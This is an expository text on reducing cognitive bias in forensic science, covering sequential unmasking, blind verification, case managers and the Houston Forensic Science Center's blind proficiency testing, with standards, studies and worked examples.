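Laboratories first have to agree on which information to withhold from examiners. Gardner, Kelley and colleagues (2019) surveyed analysts in several forensic disciplines for *What do forensic analysts consider relevant to their decision making?* and found no consensus on what was relevant. In *What types of information can and do latent print examiners review?*, Gardner and Neuman (2023) found little agreement among fingerprint examiners even about what information they could access. Supervisors were more likely than other examiners to choose not to review information. If the choice is left to each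 examiner, safeguards will therefore differ between laboratories, and sometimes within the same one.

### When examiners need context

Practitioners object that they cannot choose the right tests or interpret a trace without knowing what may have happened. The allegation helps a scientist decide whether to test a stained sheet for blood, semen or saliva. Lack of context was also part of the problem at the Queensland DNA laboratory.

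This is a strong argument for giving context to the person who plans the tests, but it does not show that the same person needs all of it when making a comparison. A fact that helps with planning can bias the comparison. Knowing that a case is a murder may justify testing more items, yet Earwaker and colleagues found that it also led people to accept poorer prints as suitable for comparison. A large laboratory can divide the tasks or appoint a case manager to filter the information. A small one may have only one qualified person, who will still know the details learned during planning when making the comparison.

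Letting examiners request more information solves only part of the problem, because they cannot ask about facts they have no reason to suspect. Whoever filters the case file must therefore know enough science to recognise that a seemingly irrelevant detail, such as the pools of blood in the Queensland cases, could reveal a faulty test.

### Current standards

The US commission's 2015 document was advisory, and the commission closed in 2017. Newer American standards are also mostly voluntary. The Organization of Scientific Area Committees (OSAC), which NIST administers, keeps a registry of standards it encourages laboratories to use, including many from the Academy Standards Board (ASB). A law or an accreditation body can make a standard compulsory, but listing it on the registry does not.

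Part 4 of the international standard ISO 21043, *Forensic sciences*, appeared in June 2025 and covers interpretation in all forensic disciplines. National standards bodies in much of Europe had to adopt it by December 2025, but that did not by itself oblige any laboratory to follow it. Under the standard, interpretation must take account of all available task-relevant information and reduce the risk of influence from anything else. A laboratory that follows it can therefore delay giving an examiner a relevant fact that could bias them, but cannot withhold the fact permanently for that reason.

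The ISO standard covers opinions based on statistical models as well as human judgment. Its general requirements oblige examiners to record any data they use in forming an opinion, though they do not classify a search score as relevant or irrelevant. An examiner who relied on a score would therefore have to document it, but could not record an influence they were unaware of.

England and Wales have stronger rules. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Code of Practice* (2025) came into force on October 2, 2025, and is legally binding for the forensic activities it covers. If a laboratory's work creates a substantial risk to an investigation or to justice, the regulator can investigate the laboratory and issue a compliance notice. The code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

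The code recommends that laboratories withhold information that is not task-relevant until the examiner has finished any stage it might influence. Fingerprint laboratories are required to have safeguards against cognitive bias, but these could include blind examination or training. A laboratory might therefore try to comply by relying heavily on training, although the evidence for withholding information is more direct than the evidence that training protects examiners.

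The Forensic Science Regulator has separate guidance on cognitive bias, first published in 2015 and since revised. It describes a general process for managing bias, the roles of investigators and scientists, and ways to reduce the risk. A laboratory that departs from guidance does not automatically breach the code, but it must be able to show how its approach meets the code's requirements.

Under the code's AFIS requirements, laboratories must understand how the search works, how often it misses the right person and what its limitations are, and must decide how many candidates examiners should compare. These requirements should help laboratories find more true matches and manage software updates, but they do not make laboratories decide whether examiners should see each candidate's rank and score. To address the risk of bias from the ranking, a laboratory would have to identify it as information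 that could influence the comparison and apply the code's general rules on bias.

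## Sequential unmasking

Sequential unmasking delays information that an examiner needs but that could bias the result, such as an exemplar. The examiner studies the evidence and records a reading of it before seeing the next piece of information. Researchers have published three versions of the method since 2008, each adding to the last.

### The 2008 proposal for DNA

In December 2007, 11 forensic scientists and academics met in Washington to discuss how expectations affect DNA analysis. Their letter, *Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008), divided the work between a case manager, who knows the case, and an analyst, who does not. The analyst first interprets only the evidence sample, deciding which alleles are present, how many people contributed and whether any alleles may have dropped out.

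The analyst must then list the alleles that would include a person as a possible contributor and those that would exclude one. The analyst next sees the profile of anyone whose DNA is expected in the sample, such as the victim, and updates the list. The laboratory calculates what share of the population has a profile that fits the list. The analyst sees the suspect's profile only after recording that figure.

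This order guards against the target-painting that Thompson described. In the earlier example of a suspect with alleles 14 and 17, the analyst would have to decide whether a 14 alone was enough, and record the 19 percent frequency that goes with that choice, before learning the suspect's alleles.

Krane and colleagues pointed out that analysts already interpret samples without a suspect's profile when police have no suspect and the laboratory searches a DNA database. Analysts can therefore do the same when police have a suspect.

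### The FBI's linear ACE-V

The FBI adopted a similar order for fingerprints. *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), the Justice Department Inspector General's follow-up to the Mayfield report, describes a linear form of ACE-V in which examiners must complete and document their analysis of a latent print before they look at any exemplar. Some other laboratories did not require this. The Inspector General attributed the FBI's greater emphasis on the linear order partly to the earlier finding of circular reasoning in the Mayfield case.

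FBI examiners trace the latent print ridge by ridge to look for signs of unusual distortion before an exemplar can influence them. They also analyse the exemplar separately before comparing the two prints. During the comparison, they generally look at the latent print, which is the poorer image, before the exemplar.

FBI managers said that tracing ridges in sequence made conclusions more reliable. The follow-up cites Haber and Haber, two critics of fingerprint methods, who expected examiners using the technique to agree closely but noted that no research had yet shown this.

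### Limits on changing the first analysis

The 2008 version let analysts change their first reading as often as they liked after seeing the reference profiles, provided they documented each change. In *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson, Meissner and colleagues (2015) objected that a documented change can be just as biased as an undocumented one, although it is easier to see. They proposed linear sequential unmasking, which requires the examiner to analyse the trace before seeing the exemplar and also limits later changes. They suggested several possible limits:

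- The laboratory could cap the number of changes, or the share of the original analysis that an examiner may change.
- Examiners could add features to the first analysis but not remove any.
- The rules for changing a feature could depend on how confident the examiner was when marking it.

Green changed five of the seven points he had encoded from the Madrid print, four of them wrongly. A ban on changes would have prevented those four mistakes, but also the one correction. A rule that allowed only additions would have stopped him from replacing his first readings, but he could still have added the five unsupported features that he later counted as agreement with Mayfield's print.

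The third option seems the most promising. Examiners might mark clear features in green, less certain ones in yellow and questionable ones in red. An examiner who had marked a ridge ending in red could later call it a split and explain why. The laboratory could prohibit changes to green features or require a blind review by another examiner. Examiners could mark everything as doubtful to keep more freedom to make changes, but Dror and colleagues suggested that a large number of doubtful features should trigger a special procedure. Before anyone saw the exemplar, several examiners would analyse the latent print independently and then agree on a reading.

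A 2015 FBI study by Ulery and colleagues, which has been cited in support of recording confidence, examined how examiners changed their marks on latent prints between analysis and comparison. In one erroneous identification, the examiner had substantially revised the marks after seeing the exemplar. This fits the circular reasoning in the Mayfield case, but a single error cannot show that revisions cause errors, because examiners also revise their marks when they reach correct conclusions.

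A revision is a more useful warning of error if it rarely accompanies correct identifications. If examiners revised something in every erroneous identification but also in 90 percent of correct ones, a revision would be only 1.1 times as common among the errors. A change to a feature marked as certain might be a much better warning. If it occurred in half of erroneous identifications and 2 percent of correct ones, it would be 25 times as common among the errors. These percentages are invented, but they show why a laboratory should record the examiner's confidence in each feature as well as any change to it.

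### Ordering all the information in a case

The first two versions mainly concern comparisons between a trace and a known sample. A pathologist or digital examiner may have no known sample, but the order in which they learn the facts of a case can still influence them. In *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, Dror and Kukucka (2021) started from evidence that people can reach different decisions when they receive the same information in a different order. Their version applies to any forensic field. It is also meant to make experts more consistent, since they often disagree even when nothing has biased them.

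The examiner still starts with the evidence itself, and irrelevant information stays out altogether. Three criteria determine the order of the rest:

- **Biasing power** is how strongly the information pushes an examiner towards a particular conclusion. Less biasing information comes first.
- **Objectivity** is how far different people would understand the information in the same way. More objective information comes first.
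- **Relevance** is how essential the information is to the task. More essential information comes first.

*Operation Makalu air crash* (Dahal, Chaudhary and Agrawal, 2022) gives examples from identifying disaster victims. Someone who hears that a missing person had a gap between the upper front teeth may be biased when examining a body, so this detail should come late. A photograph of the teeth is usually more objective than a dental chart, and the materials used in fillings and crowns matter more than a history of gum disease.

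*Biased and Biasing* (2025) applies the same order to detectives and prosecutors, who should watch camera recordings before they read eyewitness testimony. But a recording is not always more objective than the testimony. In Robert Williams's case, the footage was dark and the thief's hat obscured his face.

The criteria can also conflict. An exemplar is essential to a comparison, so its relevance favors showing it early despite its biasing power, which favors showing it late. A blurred latent print may be open to more interpretations than a clean exemplar, but it comes first because the method always starts with the evidence from the scene. The method has no comparable rule for other conflicts, so laboratories must decide which criterion matters more.

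### Filling in the worksheet

*A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) turns the three criteria into a worksheet. The user names a piece of information and its source, then rates the information's biasing power, subjectivity and irrelevance from 1 to 5. Information with high ratings should come late or not at all. The user then explains the ratings and describes how to limit any harmful influence.

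They also filled in a worksheet for the Mayfield case. The example below covers the candidate list. Its ratings and plan follow their suggestions, but the reasons are illustrative.

| Part of the worksheet | Entry |
|---|---|
| Information | Candidate list with ranks and similarity scores |
| Source | AFIS search |
| Biasing power | 4, because the list singles out one person as the most similar |
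| Subjectivity | 4, because examiners may disagree about what a high score means |
| Irrelevance | 3, because the examiner needs the candidates' prints but not their ranks |
| Plan | A colleague runs the search and shuffles the candidates. The examiner sees ranks and scores only after an initial analysis of the candidates, and must justify any change of decision. |

This entry would be better split in two, because the candidates' prints are essential and the scores are not. A single rating of 3 hides that difference, which the plan depends on.

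Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that laboratories could set cut-off ratings above which examiners never receive a piece of information. They rate comparison with a suspect's sample 4 for biasing power, so a laboratory that withheld everything rated 4 or more for bias would have to withhold the sample. A cut-off for irrelevance would work better, because on that scale the sample is rated 1 and the candidate list 3, whereas a confession, an alibi and another examiner's decision are all rated 5.

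The ratings look more precise than the evidence allows. For example, the type of crime has a suggested biasing power of 4, but the studies cited for it include Hall and Player's experiment, which found no clear effect. The rating for candidate lists relies on the first of Dror and Wertheim's experiments, which provided little evidence that rank affects missed matches. The ratings are useful for starting a discussion in a laboratory, but they do not measure how much each fact would change an examiner's conclusion.

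Who fills in the worksheet also matters. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) says that the worksheet works best before information reaches the analyst but is still effective at any later point. That is doubtful for a confession, because an analyst who rates it has already read it, and the worksheet can then only document the exposure.

The worksheet should also record when each person learned each fact. CSAFE suggests that Mayfield's religion may have biased the FBI's examiners, but the Inspector General found that they did not know his religion when they identified him. A dated record would have settled the question without interviews.

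### A procedure for a database search

A laboratory could combine the three versions into one procedure for searching a fingerprint database, as in the table below. Only the requirement to record the analysis first comes from a working protocol. The other steps are published proposals or extensions of them.

| Step | What happens | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The examiner analyses the latent print, marks its features and records how certain each one is. | The FBI required a documented analysis in 2011. Dror and colleagues proposed the confidence levels. |
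| 2 | The examiner locks this record, so that later marks go into a separate copy. | An extension of the 2008 proposal to document changes |
| 3 | A colleague runs the search using the recorded features, hides the ranks and scores, and shuffles the candidates. | Proposed by Quigley-McBride and colleagues, except that they do not specify which features the colleague should use |
| 4 | The examiner compares the latent print with every candidate and logs any change to the first analysis. | Krane and colleagues proposed documenting changes, and Dror and colleagues proposed limiting them. |
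| 5 | The examiner records a conclusion about every candidate. | An extension of the proposal by Quigley-McBride and colleagues, who require an initial analysis of the candidates at this point |
| 6 | The colleague reveals the ranks and scores. | Proposed by Quigley-McBride and colleagues |
| 7 | The examiner logs and justifies any changed conclusion, and the laboratory keeps both versions. | Proposed by Quigley-McBride and colleagues, apart from the explicit rule to keep both |

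The colleague in step 3 should use the examiner's own marks, because a second person might encode different features and the record would then no longer show which features produced the candidate list. If someone revises the marks after a failed search, the laboratory should keep each version.

Suppose an examiner records "inconclusive" for one candidate, then learns that the software gave this candidate by far the highest score and changes the conclusion to an identification. The change may be correct, but a court could see from the log that the identification depended partly on the software.

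A laboratory could also use the logs to find patterns that are not visible in a single case. If examiners changed 12 conclusions after seeing the scores, and 11 of the changes favoured the top-ranked candidate, the laboratory would have good evidence that the ranking influenced them. It would still need cases with known answers to find out whether the changes made the conclusions more accurate.

### Time, lost corrections and first impressions

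Sequential unmasking takes time because it needs a second person and more detailed records. Krane and colleagues claimed in 2009 that it had virtually no cost, which is too optimistic. If it added 15 minutes to each of 5,000 searches a year, it would take 1,250 hours, or about three-quarters of one full-time job. Examiners already mark features for the search, so some of the recording is not extra work. A busy laboratory could reserve the full procedure for unclear prints, which are the most vulnerable to bias, but clear prints with a deceptive lookalike would then not get that protection.

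A more serious objection is that strict limits could prevent useful corrections. Dror and colleagues accept that an exemplar can alert an examiner to something the examiner overlooked or misjudged. If the examiner is not allowed to add a real feature or correct a mistake, the laboratory may miss a true match.

A laboratory could allow such corrections but give them less weight. Suppose a stranger's print would appear to agree 20 percent of the time with a feature the examiner recorded before seeing the exemplar. For a feature found afterward, the rate might be 60 percent, because the examiner is then looking for agreement in an unclear area. If a true match would always show both kinds of feature, and the features are independent, treating a late feature as an early one would overstate the likelihood ratio by a factor of 3, and doing so for four late features would overstate it by a factor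 of 81. These percentages are invented, and a laboratory would have to measure the real ones before making such an adjustment. A record of when the examiner found each feature would make that measurement possible.

Sequential unmasking is also difficult when experts need context early. The 2008 letter left decisions that depend on context, such as how to extract DNA from a particular material, to the case manager. Delegating these decisions is harder in fields such as pathology, where an expert's first findings can determine which test to perform next.

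Another objection is that the first reading could become an anchor. An examiner who has recorded and locked an analysis may be reluctant to admit it was wrong, much as O'Brien's participants favoured evidence against a suspect they had named. Marking ridge features is a much weaker commitment than naming a suspect, but the same reluctance could arise when examiners must record a conclusion before seeing the scores.

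The best reply to this objection is that examiners have to look at something first, and if their first impression is going to influence them, it should come from the latent print rather than the suspect's exemplar. This reply is weaker when the latent print is so unclear that the first reading is mostly guesswork. In that case, the independent analyses that Dror and colleagues proposed for doubtful features would give the laboratory more than one starting point.

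### Recording changes and reducing errors

If examiners follow the procedure, the record shows what they concluded before and after each disclosure. This follows from the procedure's design and does not need an experiment to confirm it. It does not show whether examiners make fewer mistakes, a question critics raised soon after the first proposal.

Jeffrey Wells, a biologist at West Virginia University, agreed in 2009 that a suspect's profile should not influence the interpretation of DNA evidence. But he objected that nobody knew how common such bias was, so laboratories that adopted sequential unmasking would not know whether it had helped. Brent Ostrum, a document examiner at the Canada Border Services Agency, added that several of the studies cited in reply to Wells had tested students. He warned that a remedy introduced before anyone understood the problem could do more harm than the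 problem itself.

Krane and colleagues replied that the participants in one of those studies were better qualified than Ostrum thought. In 1984, Miller gave three forged cheques to 12 people trained in examining documents, four of whom had qualified as experts in court. Six received one suspect's handwriting along with potentially biasing information, and four of them wrongly concluded that the suspect had signed the cheques. The other six received handwriting from three people and no biasing information, and each correctly excluded all three people.

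If the four errors had been distributed at random among the 12 participants, all four would have been in the first group only about 3 percent of the time. The experiment therefore suggests that changing what examiners receive can prevent errors. But Miller changed two things at once, so the second group may have done better because they did not receive the biasing information or because they had several people's handwriting to compare. The experiment also did not vary the order in which participants received information.

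Less convincingly, Krane and colleagues also cited in their reply the one exclusion in Dror and Charlton's experiment that became an identification, and argued that a false-positive rate of at least 1 in 48 was high enough to justify action. But that change occurred in the control condition, so it is evidence that examiners are inconsistent, not that sequential unmasking would have prevented the mistake.

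Proponents' strongest argument for sequential unmasking was practical. They thought that it was cheap, that other sciences routinely used similar safeguards, and that forensic scientists were unlikely to be exempt from a general human tendency. These are good reasons to try the procedure before the evidence is complete, but they do not address Wells's point that a laboratory should also find out whether it works.

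In *Bias is persistent* (2025), Oberlader and Verschuere tested whether delaying irrelevant information reduced bias in a different task. They asked 308 informed lay people to judge how likely an offender in a fictitious case was to reoffend. Participants used an actuarial tool, which combines specified facts about an offender into a risk score. One group received only the facts the tool required, while the other two also received irrelevant information, either before or after using the tool. The irrelevant information biased participants' final judgments, and delaying it did not reduce the bias.

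The first criticism in Kukucka and Quigley-McBride's published commentary was that the experiment only delayed irrelevant information, whereas the expanded method excludes it. Oberlader and Verschuere replied in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025) that psychologists who assess offenders often have little guidance about which information is relevant, so irrelevant facts are likely to reach them. Both points are reasonable, since the experiment did not test the full method but did test what may happen when a laboratory or clinic fails to filter out irrelevant information.

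The second criticism was that participants learned the correct risk score after using the tool, which would not happen in practice. Oberlader and Verschuere said this gave everyone the same baseline. But it may also have removed one of the main benefits of delaying the information. If irrelevant facts led participants to use the tool incorrectly, the feedback corrected their score before they made their final judgment. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether a fixed order protects the first stage of an assessment.

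Third, the critics argued that the experiment could not show how participants' thinking changed as they received information. Oberlader and Verschuere accepted this and suggested asking participants in future studies to think aloud. They also called for tests with experts and tests of other parts of the method, such as documenting each change.

If the three groups were equal in size, a comparison between two of them had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, so the experiment could have missed a smaller benefit from sequencing. Even so, the result is a useful warning about final judgments made after all the information has arrived. A fingerprint examiner who hears about a confession late in a case could still be influenced by it. The conclusion recorded earlier would be protected from that influence only if the laboratory reported it and did not let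 the later one replace it.

Courts may credit a procedure before researchers have shown that it reduces errors. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite research in which mock jurors gave more weight to an expert's testimony after learning that the expert had followed procedures to limit bias. The extra weight is justified if those procedures make the expert more accurate, but if they only produce a better record, jurors may trust a mistaken identification more than they otherwise would.

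Researchers could test sequential unmasking directly by randomly assigning fingerprint examiners to two groups. One group would record and lock their analysis of the latent print before seeing an exemplar, and the other would study both prints together from the start. Both groups would judge the same difficult close non-matches and true matches. If the false identification rate was 20 percent without the fixed order and 10 percent with it, researchers would need about 200 independent decisions on non-matches in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to count missed matches, because examiners who could not revise their first reading might make fewer false identifications only by making fewer identifications overall.

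## Blind verification, case managers and blind proficiency testing

Sequential unmasking controls what one examiner sees and when. Fingerprint laboratories also have a second examiner verify conclusions, and the value of that check depends partly on whether the second examiner knows the first's conclusion. A laboratory can find out how often both examiners miss errors by mixing mock cases with known answers into real casework.

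### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose an examiner makes one false identification in every 1,000 comparisons of non-matching prints, or 1,000 in a million. A second examiner with the same error rate, whose mistakes were independent of the first examiner's, would repeat only one of them. But if the verifier knows the first conclusion and accepts 30 percent of the first examiner's errors, 300 will get through. Verification still removes most of the errors, but it lets through 300 times as many as a laboratory would expect if it assumed the two examinations were independent.

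The 30 percent is invented, and the true figure probably depends on the type of mistake. In Langenburg's small 2009 experiment, experts who knew the earlier answer caught every false identification but repeated every mistaken exclusion.

Hiding the first conclusion does not make errors independent, because both examiners still see the same prints. If one non-matching pair in 100 is a close non-match that misleads examiners 10 percent of the time, and examiners make no mistakes on the other 99, the average error rate is still one in 1,000. But every false identification now involves a close non-match, so even a blind verifier will repeat 10 percent of them, leaving 100 undetected errors per million non-matching pairs. The harder of the two pairs in the Chinese test misled examiners 28.1 percent of the time, so a blind verifier would repeat more than a quarter of the errors on it. Database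 searches make close non-matches more likely.

### Open, blind and double-blind verification

In open verification, the verifier knows the first examiner's conclusion and may see the notes behind it, while in blind verification the verifier sees neither. Double-blind verification also keeps the conclusion from the person who hands over the prints, who might reveal it by a remark or tone of voice. Detroit's rule that the officer running a line-up must not know which person is the suspect has the same purpose. A laboratory can also add decoys, pairs of prints that it knows do not match.

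| Form of verification | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Open | A second examination, and a check of the first examiner's reasoning if the verifier sees the notes | The verifier starts with an answer in mind. |
| Blind | A conclusion that the first one has not influenced | The same lookalike may mislead both examiners, or the verifier may guess the first conclusion. |
| Double-blind | Protection against accidental hints | The same lookalike may still mislead both examiners. |
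| With decoys | A reason to expect some non-matches, and a measure of how many the verifier accepts | Verifiers may reject easy decoys without a careful examination. |

A verifier who reads the notes may notice that the first examiner found a crucial feature only after seeing the exemplar. A laboratory can keep this check by having the verifier record a blind conclusion before reading the notes.

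Decoys could also replace the invented 30 percent with a measured rate. If a laboratory sent its verifiers 100 decoys labelled as identifications and they confirmed 12, their measured rate of accepting errors of that difficulty would be about 12 percent. This figure would understate the rate in casework if the decoys were easier to reject than the pairs that mislead examiners in real cases.

It is still uncertain how many more errors blind verification catches in practice than open verification. OSAC's *Blind Verifications in Friction Ridge Examinations* (2025) states that no complete, well-designed and published study compares the costs and benefits of the two methods for fingerprints. OSAC's documents recommend blind verification in several circumstances, but OSAC acknowledges that it lacks data to support those recommendations.

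Some indirect evidence comes from firearms examiners at the Houston Forensic Science Center, a public laboratory that operates independently of the police. They compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun fired them. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the first and second examiners initially disagreed in eight of 40 blind verifications. The firearms examiners also completed at least 26 mock cases between 2019 and mid-2021, in which the second examiner could usually see the first examiner's conclusion. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports only one documented consultation over a difference in conclusions from 2018 onwards.

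The gap is consistent with open verification discouraging disagreement. But managers chose the cases for blind verification, those cases may have been harder, and the examiners knew they were taking part. A higher rate of disagreement also does not show that the blind verifiers were right more often.

### What the FBI adopted after Mayfield

The FBI Laboratory reviewed its fingerprint units after the Mayfield error. *Review of FBI Latent Print Unit Processes and Recommendations* proposes, among other changes, one blind verification for each laboratory report. The first examiner would give the verifier the matched pair along with a decoy latent print and a decoy exemplar. In up to 10 percent of packages, none of the prints would match, and the comparison would be challenging.

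The Justice Department's Inspector General, in *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses*, supported using decoys but not this design. In a case with several identifications, the verifier could tell which check was blind, because it came first and was the only one with two unmarked photographs of latent prints. The verifier might then be less careful with the others. The Inspector General recommended putting non-matching decoys into a small percentage of all verifications and having someone other than the first examiner choose them. The office also suggested a second independent verification whenever a database search had led to the only identified print in a case, as happened with Mayfield.

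The FBI did not adopt the decoys. For the 2011 follow-up, its managers told the U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General that they had tried to create realistic decoys but found the work difficult and slow. They wanted a procedure that would not disrupt casework. One of the Inspector General's consultants had already warned that challenging decoys would be hard to find because examiners rarely come across close non-matches.

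Instead, the FBI required blind verification of "single conclusions", meaning cases in which an examiner identified, excluded or reached an inconclusive result on only one latent print. A single identification also had to go through ordinary open verification, whether or not it came from a database search. Blind verification was compulsory in two other situations:

- An examiner changed the analysis of a single print that the laboratory had already reported, for example after a disagreement about whether it was clear enough to use.
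- Examiners had disagreed about an identification and settled the dispute in favour of a match.

Supervisors could also order blind verification for complex prints or in any other case. They chose a verifier from a different team, who was less likely to have overheard discussion of the case, and supplied an unmarked photograph of the latent print. They sent photographs because images from the search screen would have shown that the software had proposed the candidate. Some of the cases sent for verification had ended in exclusions or inconclusive results, so a verifier could not assume that a colleague had declared a match. Examiners said they could not guess the first examiner's conclusion, although the laboratory could have tested this by asking them to guess and counting how often they were right.

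The rule covers the cases in which a lookalike is most dangerous, since a stranger's fingerprints are much less likely to resemble two different prints from the same person. But many cases with several prints still get open verification, though expectation may be strongest in those cases. An examiner who has identified a suspect from one clear print has good reason to expect that a blurred print beside it will match too. Outside the special categories, the FBI did not require anyone to verify exclusions, so many missed matches would never reach a second examiner.

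The FBI's method of settling disagreements could undo some of the benefit of blinding. The two examiners first tried to agree by discussing the case. If that failed, they studied each other's detailed analyses, and a third examiner and then more senior managers could become involved. The Inspector General had warned in 2006 that a verifier might be "talked into" agreement, and suggested that new examiners start again.

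In the example above, a blind verifier repeats 100 of the first examiner's 1,000 errors and objects to the other 900. If the first examiner persuades the verifier in 20 percent of those disputes, another 180 errors pass verification. The total of 280 is almost as high as the 300 for open verification. Discussion can also persuade the first examiner to correct a mistake, so a laboratory need not forbid it, but the laboratory should keep both original conclusions and disclose the disagreement. The FBI's 2011 rules required a record of resolved disputes in the case file but left the disputes out of the report sent to investigators.

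Those rules date from April 2011, and the FBI may have changed them since, so they should not be taken as its current policy.

The FBI also had different examiners recheck 16 earlier identifications from database searches. In each case, as in Mayfield's, the FBI had received only digital images of the latent print. The examiners did not know the original conclusions and confirmed all 16. The result is reassuring but statistically compatible with an error rate as high as 21 percent. Because every print in the project had led to an identification, anyone who knew how the FBI had chosen them could have guessed the original conclusions.

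### What a case manager does

Someone else has to prepare the package for a blind verifier. FBI supervisors did this for verification, and a case manager can do the same for the first examination. Found and Ganas (2013) described how to manage case information in handwriting examination, and Mattijssen and colleagues (2016) did so for firearms examination.

Suppose a detective sends a laboratory a print from a painted window frame, a suspect's exemplars, his criminal record and a note that he has confessed. The case manager and the detective first agree that the question is whether the suspect left the print. The manager then gives the examiner the latent print and a description of the surface. Once the examiner has recorded an analysis, the manager releases the exemplars. The manager withholds the confession and the criminal record, and logs what the examiner received and when.

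The manager also handles questions. If the examiner asks whether the frame was wet, the manager can find out without the examiner talking to the detective, who might mention the confession. The manager's work may not require a new hire. At ten minutes a case, 3,000 cases a year would take 500 hours, a little under a third of one full-time job.

Case managers can introduce bias themselves because they know everything about the case. A manager who believes a confession might accept an identification but ask the examiner to recheck an exclusion. In the retests by Ulery and colleagues, examiners changed almost one correct exclusion in ten to "no conclusion", so sending back only the exclusions could leave a similar share of innocent suspects under suspicion, even if the examiner knew nothing about the case. A manager should have to give a reason for every repeat examination and apply the same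 rule to welcome and unwelcome results.

Blind verification does not replace this filtering. If both examiners know about the confession, it can influence them both even when neither knows the other's conclusion.

### How Houston tests its examiners

A blind verifier knows that the task is a check but does not know the first examiner's conclusion. In a blind proficiency test, examiners believe the case is ordinary work, and the laboratory already knows the correct answer. Houston has run such tests since September 2015, starting with toxicology and later adding drugs, firearms, biology, fingerprints and digital evidence.

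The laboratory's Quality Division, which is separate from the sections it tests, prepares the cases. Hundl and colleagues describe how the division's staff invent a suspect with an online name generator, choose a Houston address from a map and obtain a case number from the police records system. They pack the evidence as an officer would and take it to the police property room. A request for analysis is then submitted under the name of a real officer who has agreed to this. The Quality Division tells the officer about each test so that he or she will not reveal it if an examiner calls with a question.

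The local AFIS administrator let the laboratory add five sets of staff members' prints under false names so that it could test fingerprint searches. These staff members leave prints on a smooth surface, varying the pressure and twisting their fingers to create distortion. The mock crimes are always property or other nonviolent offences, because in such cases examiners search only the local database and not the state and federal ones, which hold the same people's prints under their real names.

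By the end of 2018, the laboratory had completed 901 blind samples. Forty were the firearms blind verifications, in which the examiners knew they were taking part. Analysts recognised 51 (5.9 percent) of the other 861 as tests.

| Type of work | Mock cases completed | Recognised as tests |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 (3.4%) |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 (10.9%) |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 (0.9%) |
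| Developing fingerprints on objects | 34 | 3 (8.8%) |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 (12.0%) |
| Forensic biology | 16 | 0 |
| Digital forensics | 10 | 0 |
| Audio and video | 4 | 0 |

Small details sometimes revealed that a case was a test. The handwriting on some toxicology forms was too neat for a police officer, so the Quality Division's staff began to write with their other hand. One examiner noticed fingerprints on a crowbar in places where nobody would normally hold it. Examiners recognised only one fingerprint comparison test, which listed the Quality Division in its record of who had handled the evidence.

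Analysts received a coffee-shop gift card for correctly reporting a test and lost a dollar for a wrong guess. This encouraged them to report their suspicions, but the 5.9 percent is still a minimum because some may have suspected a test without being sure enough to say so.

### What counted as a satisfactory result

Hundl and colleagues report that all 901 results were satisfactory, but an examiner could get a satisfactory result without finding the right answer. In the fingerprint searches, for example, a test was satisfactory if the software failed to return the right person and the examiner identified nobody. Two other cases exposed weaknesses without counting as failures. An analyst captured only part of some text messages on a phone, and staff overlooked a request to look for fingerprints on a drugs package. The laboratory changed its procedures after both.

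The early fingerprint results also provide little evidence about false identifications. Only six of the 107 comparison cases went on to a full confirmation after the search, and examiners identified the right person in all six. With so few cases, the true error rate at that stage could have been as high as 46 percent.

*Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) studied a larger set of 376 latent prints from 144 mock cases, submitted over about two and a half years. In a podcast about the study, Ray and Langenburg said that the laboratory had found no false identifications. That is encouraging, but an error rate should not be calculated from all 376 prints, because those too poor to search gave examiners no opportunity to identify the wrong person.

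Neuman and colleagues analysed 558 decisions by firearms examiners in 51 mock cases reported between December 2015 and June 2021. They found that no examiner had matched items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun. But examiners answered "inconclusive" in 119 of 386 same-gun comparisons (31 percent) and 106 of 143 different-gun comparisons (74 percent). A false identification was possible only in the different-gun comparisons, and examiners reached a definite conclusion in only 37 of those.

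In these tests, inconclusive results were about 2.4 times as common when the items came from different guns as when they came from the same gun. A court that treated such a result as neutral would overlook evidence in the suspect's favour. The rates may not apply to ordinary cases, because the laboratory made many of the comparisons difficult on purpose. The laboratory reasonably accepts "inconclusive" when the marks do not support a firmer answer, because forcing examiners to choose would produce more errors.

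The programme is still running. According to a quality report in the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026), it exceeded expectations in September and October, but this describes the programme's progress and is not an error rate.

### Why declared tests can overstate accuracy

Accredited laboratories must test their examiners' proficiency, but most of these tests are open, meaning examiners know they are being tested. As a result, they may work more slowly, ask a colleague for help or avoid a risky conclusion. Commercial tests also tend to be easier than casework. In firearms examination, for instance, Neuman and colleagues note that the expected answer is usually a clear identification or elimination. A test that arrives in its own packaging also cannot show whether the laboratory would have mislabelled the evidence or lost part of the request.

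Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study that sent laboratories both declared tests and disguised samples. The laboratories made more false positive and more false negative errors on the disguised samples. The study is good evidence that laboratories can perform differently when they know they are being tested, but it is too old to show how large the difference is now.

If examiners make false identifications ten times as often in casework as in declared tests, and recognise true matches equally well in both, an identification presented in court is only a tenth as strong as the tests suggest.

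Examiners who know that any case might be a test may be more careful with every case. The test results would still reflect how they handle real cases, because those would get the same extra care.

Blind testing remains uncommon. *Characterizing verification and blind proficiency testing at forensic laboratories* (Neuman, Hong and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2014 government survey of 409 publicly funded American laboratories, in which 97 percent used some form of proficiency testing but only 10 percent used blind tests. Federal laboratories were much more likely to use blind tests than state or local ones.

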